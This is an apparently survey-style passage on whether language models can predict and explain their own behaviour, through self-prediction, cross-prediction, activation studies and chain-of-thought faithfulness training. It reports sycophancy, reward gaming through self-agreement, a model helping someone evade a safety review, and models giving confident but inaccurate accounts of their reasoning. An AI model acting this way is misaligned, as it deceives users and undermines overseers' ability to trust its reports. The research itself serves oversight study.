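RLCR and related methods can only be used when the correct answers are known. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to avoid this requirement by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself about what it can do. The model invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges eight times whether each task is feasible, and the reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. If six of the eight judgements are "feasible", the reward is 0.75.

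After 30 rounds, the share of consistent judgements about self-generated tasks rose from 33.6% to 43.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Kale and Dhami describe the Llama result as a gain of 28%, which is relative to the starting score. This test is close to what the training rewarded, but the models also improved at recognising unanswerable questions in an outside dataset. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen.

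The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task. A model that called every task feasible would always agree with itself and earn the maximum reward, even if it failed every task. Kale and Dhami saw a milder form of this problem when models began producing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, because these made agreement easier. In response, they filtered out near-duplicates, badly formed tasks, and tasks containing words such as "image" or "video", which make it easy for a text-only model to recognise a task as infeasible.

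### Rewarding agreement with the user

A reward can also harm calibration when its designers didn't intend it to affect confidence. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, and people may prefer a reply that agrees with them even when they are wrong. Training on these ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, and encourage a model to sound sure of false claims.

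In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a deliberately exaggerated reward for sycophancy. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to half a point more for words that expressed certainty. Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions and used the probability it assigned to its chosen option as its confidence.

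The calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The change is in the expected direction but is not the collapse that the title implies. Sahoo suggests that the model's earlier training made it resistant, since it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts before the experiment. The training was also short, and the test did not measure the confidence that the model expressed in words, which a reward for sounding certain would affect most directly.

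Sahoo then adjusted the models' probabilities using 200 questions with known answers. On the remaining 800 questions, this lowered the sycophantic model's calibration error from 0.107 to 0.042 and the original model's from 0.101 to 0.060. The adjustment could therefore repair most of any damage the training had done to these probabilities.

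## Language models finetuned to predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict simpler properties of their answers than correctness, such as the second letter, which a program can check without an answer key. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to do this has privileged access to its own behaviour. Their cross-prediction test has become the standard way to check for such access, but researchers disagree about what its result means.

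### The hypothetical question

The researchers first collected each model's real answers. They set the temperature to 0, which removes the randomness in how a model picks its words, so the model always chose the most likely word. They then put the same prompt inside a hypothetical question, which asked the model what the second character of its output would be if it were given that prompt. In one example, the model completes "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct prediction is "i".

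To reply, the model had to work out its answer and extract part of it without writing the answer down. Other questions covered the answer's first or third word, whether the answer began with a vowel, whether a multiple-choice answer was one of two named options, and whether the model had chosen the option that would bring in more money.

The roughly 30,000 training examples came from six sets of prompts: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and choices involving wealth or power. The test used six other sets, including story sentences, sequences of animals and exam questions. The properties stayed the same, so a model that had learned to predict the second letter of its Wikipedia completions had to predict the second letter of its answers to the animal sequences. The test therefore shows whether the skill carries over to new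 prompts, but not whether it does to new questions about the model.

Binder and colleagues compared the results with a baseline of always guessing the model's most common answer to that type of question. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time. Only accuracy above the baseline shows that a model can predict how its answers differ between prompts.

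Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the held-out sets from 32.6%, close to the baseline, to 49.4%. The trained model beat the baseline on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its answer. Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer at all. Before finetuning, models refused about half of the hypothetical questions or replied in the wrong form, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong.

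Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four newer models. Accuracy on held-out kinds of behaviour rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 52.9% to 64.7% for Gemma-4-31B and from 62.2% to 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Guessing the most common answer would have scored between 38% and 43%. Newer models can therefore learn the skill as the 2024 models did, although the training barely improved their knowledge of their general tendencies.

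### Can another model learn to do it as well?

A model could learn from its training examples that it often repeats the last item in a list. It would then predict itself better, but so would any other model that saw the same examples. To separate this kind of learning from privileged access, Binder and colleagues ran a cross-prediction test. They trained Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then asked both models to predict Llama's answers to new prompts, and repeated the test with the roles reversed.

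| Model whose answers are predicted | Its accuracy about itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama predicted them, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4 had a similar advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points, perhaps because it was too weak to work out an answer and extract a property from it in one go.

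The researchers checked whether GPT-4o needed more examples. Its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, which is slightly higher than in the main comparison but still 13 points below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself. They also measured how well the models predicted themselves before training, in case Llama had started with an advantage. Only GPT-4o scored above the baseline, and the margin was small.

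Further evidence comes from predictions of how often a model gives each answer. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict the second letter "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, not its probability. Yet on animal sequences, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. Llama showed no clear advantage of this kind on multiple-choice questions or on questions about its ethical choices.

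Self-trained models also had no advantage in predicting whether outside pressure would change their answers. Llama learned to predict whether it would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. The researchers found no advantage for hints in the prompt either. When Karvonen and colleagues cite the experiment as finding no privileged access, they are referring to these hint tasks and not to its main result. (Their own cross-prediction test, on questions about edited prompts, found no advantage either.)

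### Predictions that follow a change in behaviour

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 answers written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained ordinary prompts and answers but no hypothetical questions. The finetuning also changed how GPT-4o answered prompts outside the training set. In the paper's illustration, the model's answer changes from "Somalia" to "China", so the correct prediction of the answer's second letter changes from "o" to "h".

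On held-out prompts where the answer had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself during self-prediction training, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. The predictions did not follow the change completely, and the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 of Claude's answers.

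*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests a simple way that training a model's behaviour can also improve its predictions of that behaviour. The study finetuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with words drawn at random from a list of 50. Afterwards, the model was also better at predicting its first or second word, although it had never trained on that question. It could predict the first word by ignoring the question and responding to the prompt. Binder and colleagues avoided this shortcut by asking about properties of the response, such as its second letter, so that a model that had learned to say "China" would still need another step to reply "h".

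### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their own answers by self-simulation. A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which runs the input through the network's layers in order. Suppose a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". When someone asks for the second letter of its completion, the early layers could work out "Fuji", as they would for the original prompt, and later layers could then extract the "u".

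Such a simulation would explain why a model's predictions change when its behaviour changes, since both depend on the same weights. It would also explain how a model could predict the probabilities of answers that never appeared in its training examples. If its layers represent several possible answers at once, with different strengths, it can use all of them to make the prediction.

Self-simulation should fail when an answer is too long to work out in one forward pass. The models did fail on such answers, doing no better than the baseline at predicting whether a film review they write would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. To predict a name that first appears in the third sentence of a story, a model might have to work out the two preceding sentences internally. These failures fit the hypothesis but don't confirm it, because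 long answers would be hard to predict by other methods too.

Binder and colleagues did not look inside the models to check whether the simulation takes place. Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar hypothesis. They suggest that the model already computes its answer to a single prompt, so finetuning only has to connect that information to the question. This could be why the training works so quickly.

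They also saw a possible side effect of self-simulation in models without this training. In one preliminary test, they showed a model the exact questions that another model had answered and asked how the other model would behave. Its predictions correlated more strongly with its own behaviour (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21). Reading the questions seems to have prompted the model to answer them in its own way, even though it was asked about another model. This is weak evidence, because models' advantage in predicting themselves on that test did not recur in the final data.

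### The objection from similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model could be the best predictor of its own behaviour simply because it resembles itself more closely than any other model does. GPT-4o, for example, may predict Llama badly because the two models learned from different data and have different habits. A fair comparison would use a second model almost identical to the first.

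Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, without finetuning them. Some differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights. The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences S₁ and S₂:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

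For the prompted measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English or whether each sentence was acceptable, then compared the probabilities of the possible replies.

If a model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match the direct preferences of a near-identical model B. Song and colleagues calculated this match for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself, and checked whether the self-pairs matched better than model similarity would predict. They measured similarity using both the models' known origins and the correlation between their direct preferences.

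They found no such advantage. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's prompted preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a copy with a different random start, a version trained to follow instructions, or a relative of another size. Only the probabilities of unrelated models matched less well, with a correlation 0.03 lower. After the researchers accounted for similarity between models, a model's preferences matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

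They repeated the test with word prediction, where a model chose which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items each of Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings had no correct answer, so the models' answers could differ more. Self-pairs again showed no advantage.

The models answered the questions about grammar well above chance, so they had not simply misunderstood them. But the correlation between a model's prompted preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Asking a model about a sentence is therefore a poor way to learn what probability it gives that sentence.

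This is weaker evidence about the models that Binder and colleagues trained. Song and colleagues tested models without self-prediction training, and Binder and colleagues had also found almost no self-knowledge before training. The questions also differ. A model can answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" from what it has read about grammar, without consulting its own probabilities, but it can't get the second letter of its own answer that way. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger closed models, might give a positive result.

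### What a near-copy can know

Self-simulation would produce the pattern that Song and colleagues found. Suppose a model predicts itself correctly every time by simulating its own answers. A near-copy that gives the same answers to 90% of prompts could simulate its own answers too, and would predict the original correctly 90% of the time. A model that gives the same answers to 40% of prompts would be correct 40% of the time. Accuracy rises steadily with similarity, with no extra jump for the model itself, even though each model uses information from its own computation.

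A model may be simulating itself even if it predicts its own behaviour no better than another model does. But the information it gains wouldn't then be private in any strong sense, because anyone with a near-copy of the model could get it too. Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction test can't show whether a near-copy would do as well, because they chose models that behave differently. Researchers could find out by training a near-copy on the first model's behaviour and comparing how accurately the two models predict it.

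*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar with internal states, training models to describe patterns in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a pattern that appears when the text mentions Tokyo, New York or Paris might stand for city names. One of these models was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and others were more or less closely related to it.

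| Model trained to give the descriptions | Agreement with reference descriptions | Accuracy on ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained to follow instructions) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a larger relative) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (an unrelated model) | 70.3 | 21.1 |

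Both scores are out of 100. The left score compares the descriptions with existing ones for the same patterns, and the right score measures how well descriptions of activations from ordinary text predict where those activations are strong.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, and the same model did far better than Qwen. But its close relatives did about as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Results from the larger Llama support this. Its activations are a different size, so it needed an extra layer to translate the smaller model's activations. When that layer started from random weights, the larger model scored only 63.9 and 12.6. It reached the scores in the table after the researchers trained the layer to match the two models' activations beforehand.

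Other comparisons leave the question open for the same reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict what the model will do on other questions. The model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But the other models all came from unrelated families, so either privileged access or similarity could explain the advantage.

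*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether four models could tell from a prompt and a sentence if a model had written the sentence at a high or low temperature. A model with privileged access should judge its own temperature better than another model can. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than that of other models. They may be inferring it from the text, since a sentence written at a high temperature tends to look odd to any reader.

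### Access without awareness

Lindsey (2025) accepts parts of both positions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey interprets the results as showing that models predict themselves better than other models can, because a model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, the concepts and associations it formed in training. But none of this shows that a model is aware of how it processes information.

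In the Mount Fuji example, the model associates the sentence with "Fuji", where another model might have learned "Everest". It can use this association to produce the "u" without representing anything like "I am about to say Fuji". Lindsey therefore prefers to call the ability self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. Binder and colleagues use "introspection" more broadly, for any knowledge a model has about itself that could not be derived from its training data, so part of the dispute is about what to call the ability.

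Lindsey counts a model's report as introspection in the narrower sense only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes. The model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just put the state into words. A model that says "love" because someone stimulated its activations for love doesn't meet this last condition.

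Lindsey tested for this kind of awareness by recording the activations that represent a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding them to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. This is more direct evidence about internal states than correctly predicting a second letter, but the models failed most of the time, and Lindsey did not show directly that they represented their own states.

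In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model that detects an injected concept may only be detecting that something is unusual. They gave four open models a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but they did not alter its activations. The models still often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

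Singh and colleagues agree with Lindsey about the experiment by Binder and colleagues. They argue that self-simulation would count as privileged access but would not require the model to represent its own states. They liken a self-simulating model to an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a model that represents its own states to a program that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Both kinds of process could give the same answers, so accurate predictions alone can't show which one produced them. Telling them apart would take evidence from inside the model. A model that perfectly predicts the second letter of its answer might still be unable to report why it chose that word.

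## Training models to say how a changed prompt would change their answer

A model that can predict the second letter of its answer may still be unable to say what led it to that answer. One way to teach it is to ask what it would have answered if part of the prompt had been missing. Suppose an exam question comes with the line "Hint: A", and the model answers A. The model must say whether it would still answer A without the hint. To get the label, a program deletes the hint and asks the question again. If the model now answers B, the hint changed its answer, and the correct reply is that it would answer B without the hint.

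Li and colleagues, who trained models to describe activations, also trained them to predict how a changed prompt would change their answers. They added random hints to questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and worded the hints so that they changed Qwen3-8B's answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, and 8.9% of its replies were fully correct. After training, 83.4% were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 58.1%. When the models were trained to predict Llama instead, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen scored 56.7%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. But Qwen and Llama are unrelated, so this advantage could come from privileged access or simply from a model being more similar to itself than to the other.

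Li and colleagues scored each trained model on how well it described the model it had been before training. Since training can change behaviour, a model could do well on this test and still be wrong about how it behaves after training.

### Labels that describe an older model

Guo and colleagues checked whether trained models describe their old behaviour or their current behaviour. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of three tasks:

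| Task | Part of the prompt to remove | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | A hint naming one of the four options | The option the model chooses |
| Personal conflicts described on Reddit | An instruction that presents the story as someone else's post | Whether the model says the writer was in the wrong |
| Harmful and harmless requests | A description of the user, such as a teacher of sex education | Whether the model refuses |

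The labels came from the original model, and the researchers never updated them. The loss gave equal weight to the prediction loss on these labels and the KL penalty on behaviour.

The penalty did not stop behavioural drift. By the end of training on the MMLU task, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on about 86% of questions. On the rest, the old labels no longer described the trained model's behaviour. For example, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. If the trained model had only learned to imitate its labels, it would still say that removing the hint would change its answer to B.

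The trained model usually described its new behaviour. When the correct replies for the old and new behaviour differed, its prediction matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on the MMLU task, 82% on the Reddit stories and 63% on the requests. On all held-out MMLU questions, its predictions matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling. They also found it on the MMLU task in four other models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

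Without the KL penalty, the effect reversed, and the model's predictions described the original model better than the trained one. The trained model's agreement with the original's pairs of answers also fell to about 54%. In these experiments, KL regularisation therefore both limited the drift and determined whether the model could describe its changed behaviour or mostly described its old behaviour.

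### Evidence that the model simulates itself

Guo and colleagues found no sign of a simpler explanation, that drift had made the model easier to predict, like the commuter who cycles every day. The model's answers stayed about as varied as before, and it did well both when removing the hint changed its answer and when it didn't.

They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to describe the drifted model. Its predictions were right 78.5% of the time, the same accuracy the drifted model had when describing the original. If drift had made the behaviour easier to learn, the fresh copy should have done better. The drifted model described itself about ten percentage points more accurately than the copy described it.

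This result also bears on the objection from similarity, because the fresh copy was a near-copy of the model it had to describe. It started from the same weights and learned from the drifted model's behaviour, but predicted that behaviour less accurately than the drifted model did. It also described its own behaviour better than the behaviour in its labels. Self-simulation would explain both findings, because a model that predicts a near-copy by simulating itself is right only where the two behave alike.

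The researchers looked for self-simulation with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations from one question to the other, at one layer and one text position at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the prediction. If the model uses the same computation for both, a copy that strongly affects one should strongly affect the other.

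The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the KL penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. This is good evidence that training taught the model to use its answering process when making predictions.

However, these correlations are for the answer the model gives when it sees the hint. To judge whether the hint mattered, the model must also work out what it would answer without the hint. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with that second answer, the effects were about half as large. The effects were correlated only when the activations came from a question where removing the hint would change the answer, and the researchers can't explain why there was no correlation in the other direction. The second test is also noisier, because the text at the patched positions differs between the two prompts. It therefore remains unclear how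 the model works out what it would have said without the hint.

### How accurate the labels need to be

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to describe itself if its training labels mostly agree with its current behaviour throughout training. The KL penalty would then help by keeping the behaviour close to the labels.

To test this, they generated new labels at every training step, making a chosen share match the model's current behaviour and replacing the rest with random wrong ones. When at least 70% of the labels were right, the model described itself better than it described the original model. At 60% or below, it described both badly. The model's behaviour matched the original's about half the time in every run, so how close it stayed to the original doesn't explain the difference.

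The 70% threshold does not always hold. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on labels that described Llama, only 53% of which were also correct for the original Qwen. The KL penalty kept the trained model's behaviour close to the original Qwen's. The trained Qwen still described itself better than it described either Llama or the original Qwen, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. The results may differ because the threshold experiment used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times higher than usual. At the usual rate, even many wrong labels did little harm.

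The learning rate results are also direct evidence against the proposed explanation, which implies that a higher rate should weaken the effect by making behaviour drift further from the labels. At the lowest of the six rates the researchers tried, the model described itself no better than it described the original. As the rate rose, it became less accurate about both models, but its advantage in describing itself grew because its accuracy about the original fell faster. Guo and colleagues suggest that larger steps may push the model to make its predictions with the computation it already uses to answer.

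The effect also depends on the training method. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full finetuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, whose number is set by the rank. On the MMLU task, the effect was missing at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96, and grew up to 256, the highest rank tested, though behaviour drifted at every rank. There is strong support for the finding that models can come to describe their current behaviour, but nobody can yet fully explain when it happens.

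### Behaviour learned without labels

If a model's predictions about itself change along with its behaviour, developers could train it to describe itself once, then train it on other things. Guo and colleagues tested this with invented science questions that no model could know the answers to, about things like "pseudoalloy microphases". They trained Qwen on the labels for ordinary MMLU questions and, at the same time, on answers to the invented questions. They never trained it to say how a hint would affect those answers.

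The model did so correctly for 90.5% of the invented questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. On the new questions, it tended to follow the hint, so it had to report the more or less arbitrary answer it would have given without it. A model that had not trained on the invented questions predicted those answers no better than chance.

They also combined the training with more ordinary material, such as real chatbot conversations, unusually warm replies that make models more sycophantic, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. In each case the model's behaviour changed, and its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. This could help developers notice side effects of training, such as a rise in sycophancy, without collecting new labels.

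But the model can report only the kinds of change that its labels contain. In the refusal task, removing the description of the user hardly ever turned the original model's compliance into a refusal, so the trained model never learned to report that its response would change to a refusal. An overseer would most want that report when a user got harmful help by claiming, for example, to be a novelist.

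### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

With a planted hint, researchers know which words to remove. In an ordinary conversation, they first have to find out which words mattered. CHIVE, the automated investigation method of Karvonen and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. The model under study writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
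2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour.
3. The second model then proposes causes and edits the prompt to test them. The model under study responds to each edited prompt, and a third model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
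4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = Math.floor(Math.random() × max) + min

Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because it picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. Gemma made a mistake of this kind in 26 of 30 responses.

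The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" were causing the errors. When it renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 was wrong. With "upper" and "lower", about 57% were wrong. Removing the rest of the program made no real difference. Adding a comment to explain what the two numbers do didn't help much either, since 73% of responses were still wrong. Gemma apparently relied on the usual meanings of the names, even though it usually worked through the arithmetic correctly before summarising the range.

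Other causes are more relevant to safety. When a model helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review, the investigator traced the model's behavior to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into training questions. Each question describes the behaviour, how often it occurs and an edit to the prompt, and asks whether the edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. The answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. They left out cases in between. The investigator had also thought the edits that had no effect were worth testing, so the model can't find the right answers just by rejecting implausible edits.

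The researchers trained two models with LoRA. Claude Opus investigated the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, which could therefore have learned from the judgement of a much stronger model. To avoid this, they had the larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, investigate itself.

### Does the skill carry over?

The training contained no examples designed around planted hints, so Karvonen and colleagues used hints to test whether the skill carries over. In one test, users described a personal conflict and gave their own opinion of who was at fault. In the other, MMLU questions came with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. In every case the model's answer agreed with the hint, and the model had to say whether it would have given the same answer without it. In half the cases it would have. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversations and answered the same question about the model.

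| Predictor | User's opinion: influence detected | User's opinion: false alarms | MMLU cue: influence detected | MMLU cue: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
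| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the smaller model said that nearly every hint had influenced it, while the larger model said that almost none had. Training improved both, and the smaller model became better than Opus at recognizing the influence of users' opinions. But the larger model still missed 89% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict. Karvonen and colleagues note that it ranked the cases better than its answers suggest, so part of the problem may be that it says yes too rarely.

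On new CHIVE investigations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. Each model's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one. The trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus, both on ordinary conversations and on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models in risky situations. Before claims with vague causes were filtered out, the smaller trained model scored 0.015 higher than Opus and the larger one scored 0.033 higher.

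This result is impressive for the smaller model, because Opus is far more capable. But Opus had no access to the models' internals and no training on their behaviour, so an overseer could get predictions of similar quality by showing the conversation to a strong outside model.

### No sign of privileged access

Karvonen and colleagues also ran a cross-prediction test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one copy of each model on 23,944 examples about itself and a second copy on the same number about the other model. Models trained to predict themselves never did better than the other model trained to predict them. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in the hint task, including on the simpler question of whether the answer would change.

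Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Privileged access may be fragile and appear only in some set-ups. Alternatively, models may have to learn the target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are varied, before they can learn to use information about themselves.

Another possible reason is that models may predict their behaviour by simulating it, which would be harder for long answers. In the hint task of Li and colleagues, the answer was a single letter, which the model might work out in one forward pass. CHIVE asks about behaviour that can emerge over hundreds of words, and Binder and colleagues had already found that models can't predict such properties of their long answers. The training method may also have contributed. Karvonen and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 64, and Guo and colleagues found no introspective coupling in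 Qwen3-8B at that rank.

Information about the model's internals didn't help outside readers either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that translate Gemma's activations into words or labelled features, and asked it to predict how prompt edits would affect Gemma. Opus scored 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

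In a further experiment, the researchers added a KL penalty on ordinary conversations when training Qwen3-8B, to see whether it would improve the predictions. The resulting model differed from the original about as little as a copy whose weights have been compressed to four bits. The penalty also preserved the model's ability to reason in writing, which training without the penalty had damaged. But its predictions were no more accurate. That makes sense if the model was relying on general knowledge of how models like it behave, because small changes during training would hardly affect that knowledge.

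The penalty is still useful because, with it, a developer could add this training after all the other training without changing how the finished model behaves. Blandfort and Pawar found that training on behavioural records can otherwise change the behaviour the model is learning to predict.

### Explanations that mislead strong readers

A yes-or-no question helps only if someone already suspects the right cause, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The training examples were the investigator's reports, rewritten in the first person, with each cause followed by the experiments that supported it.

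They first asked the models why they had given answers that agreed with a hint. An explanation counted as correct if it mentioned the hint when the hint had mattered and left it out when it hadn't. The larger model improved from 59% to 68%, slightly better than Opus 4.8 at 64%. The smaller model did not improve. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't, so its explanations were almost no help in identifying the real cause.

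The researchers then gave the explanations to five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and asked them to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest of the five but made the strongest less accurate than they had been with the conversation alone. The trained models had learned to describe specific experiments confidently, but often wrongly. The strongest models could already predict well from the conversation, so relying on these descriptions could reduce their accuracy more.

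This may understate what the models learned. When a behaviour had one clear trigger, the trained models mentioned that trigger more often than the untrained ones. But the same automated method produced both the training examples and the test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

The training examples report real experiments, but the model runs none when it writes its own explanation. Training rewards it for writing text that resembles such a report, so an explanation can sound more like a careful investigation without being more accurate. A reader can't tell which of the claimed results are true without running the model on the edited prompts.

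### Training the written reasoning

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains the reasoning a model writes before its answer (its chain of thought) instead of asking the model a question afterwards. A second model reads this reasoning and predicts how the first would answer a changed prompt. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If not, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention what influenced its answer, and is trained on the new version.

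In one prompt, a user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last donut, and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, the model reasoned that the action was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. The training makes sycophancy visible but doesn't discourage it.

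With planted cues, the training raised the share of influenced answers that the reader detected on one set of logic problems from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The score, which combines this share with the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly identifies, rose by 35 points. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes, such as asking which item is least common instead of most common. On the same logic problems, this training improved the reader's predictions by only 2 points.

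Karvonen and colleagues cite this contrast as a sign that results with hints overstate how well such methods work in general. The comparison is rough, because the two gains were measured differently and come from separately trained models. But Hase and Potts also found that training on one kind of change did not help with the other.

On two of four datasets, even the small gains on varied questions came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. The consistency made the answers easier to predict, and predictions improved just as they would have if the reader had seen only the answer. The same ambiguity affects any self-prediction objective.

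The training also worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as one that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53 to 57 for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer.

### From the reasoning to the answer

People who use a model often see only its final answer, so they may never see an admission in its reasoning. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge in its reasoning when a user's suggestion had influenced it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on answers that depended on the suggestion and on answers that didn't. The model scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50, which is chance, in the statement that accompanied its answer.

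Their own method, CREDIT, trains the model directly on that statement. The model ends each response with a line saying which information it relied on. The researchers remove the information and collect four new answers. If at most one matches the answer that the information supported, they count the information as influential. If at least three match, they count it as not influential. They correct the last line accordingly, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and train the model on the result.

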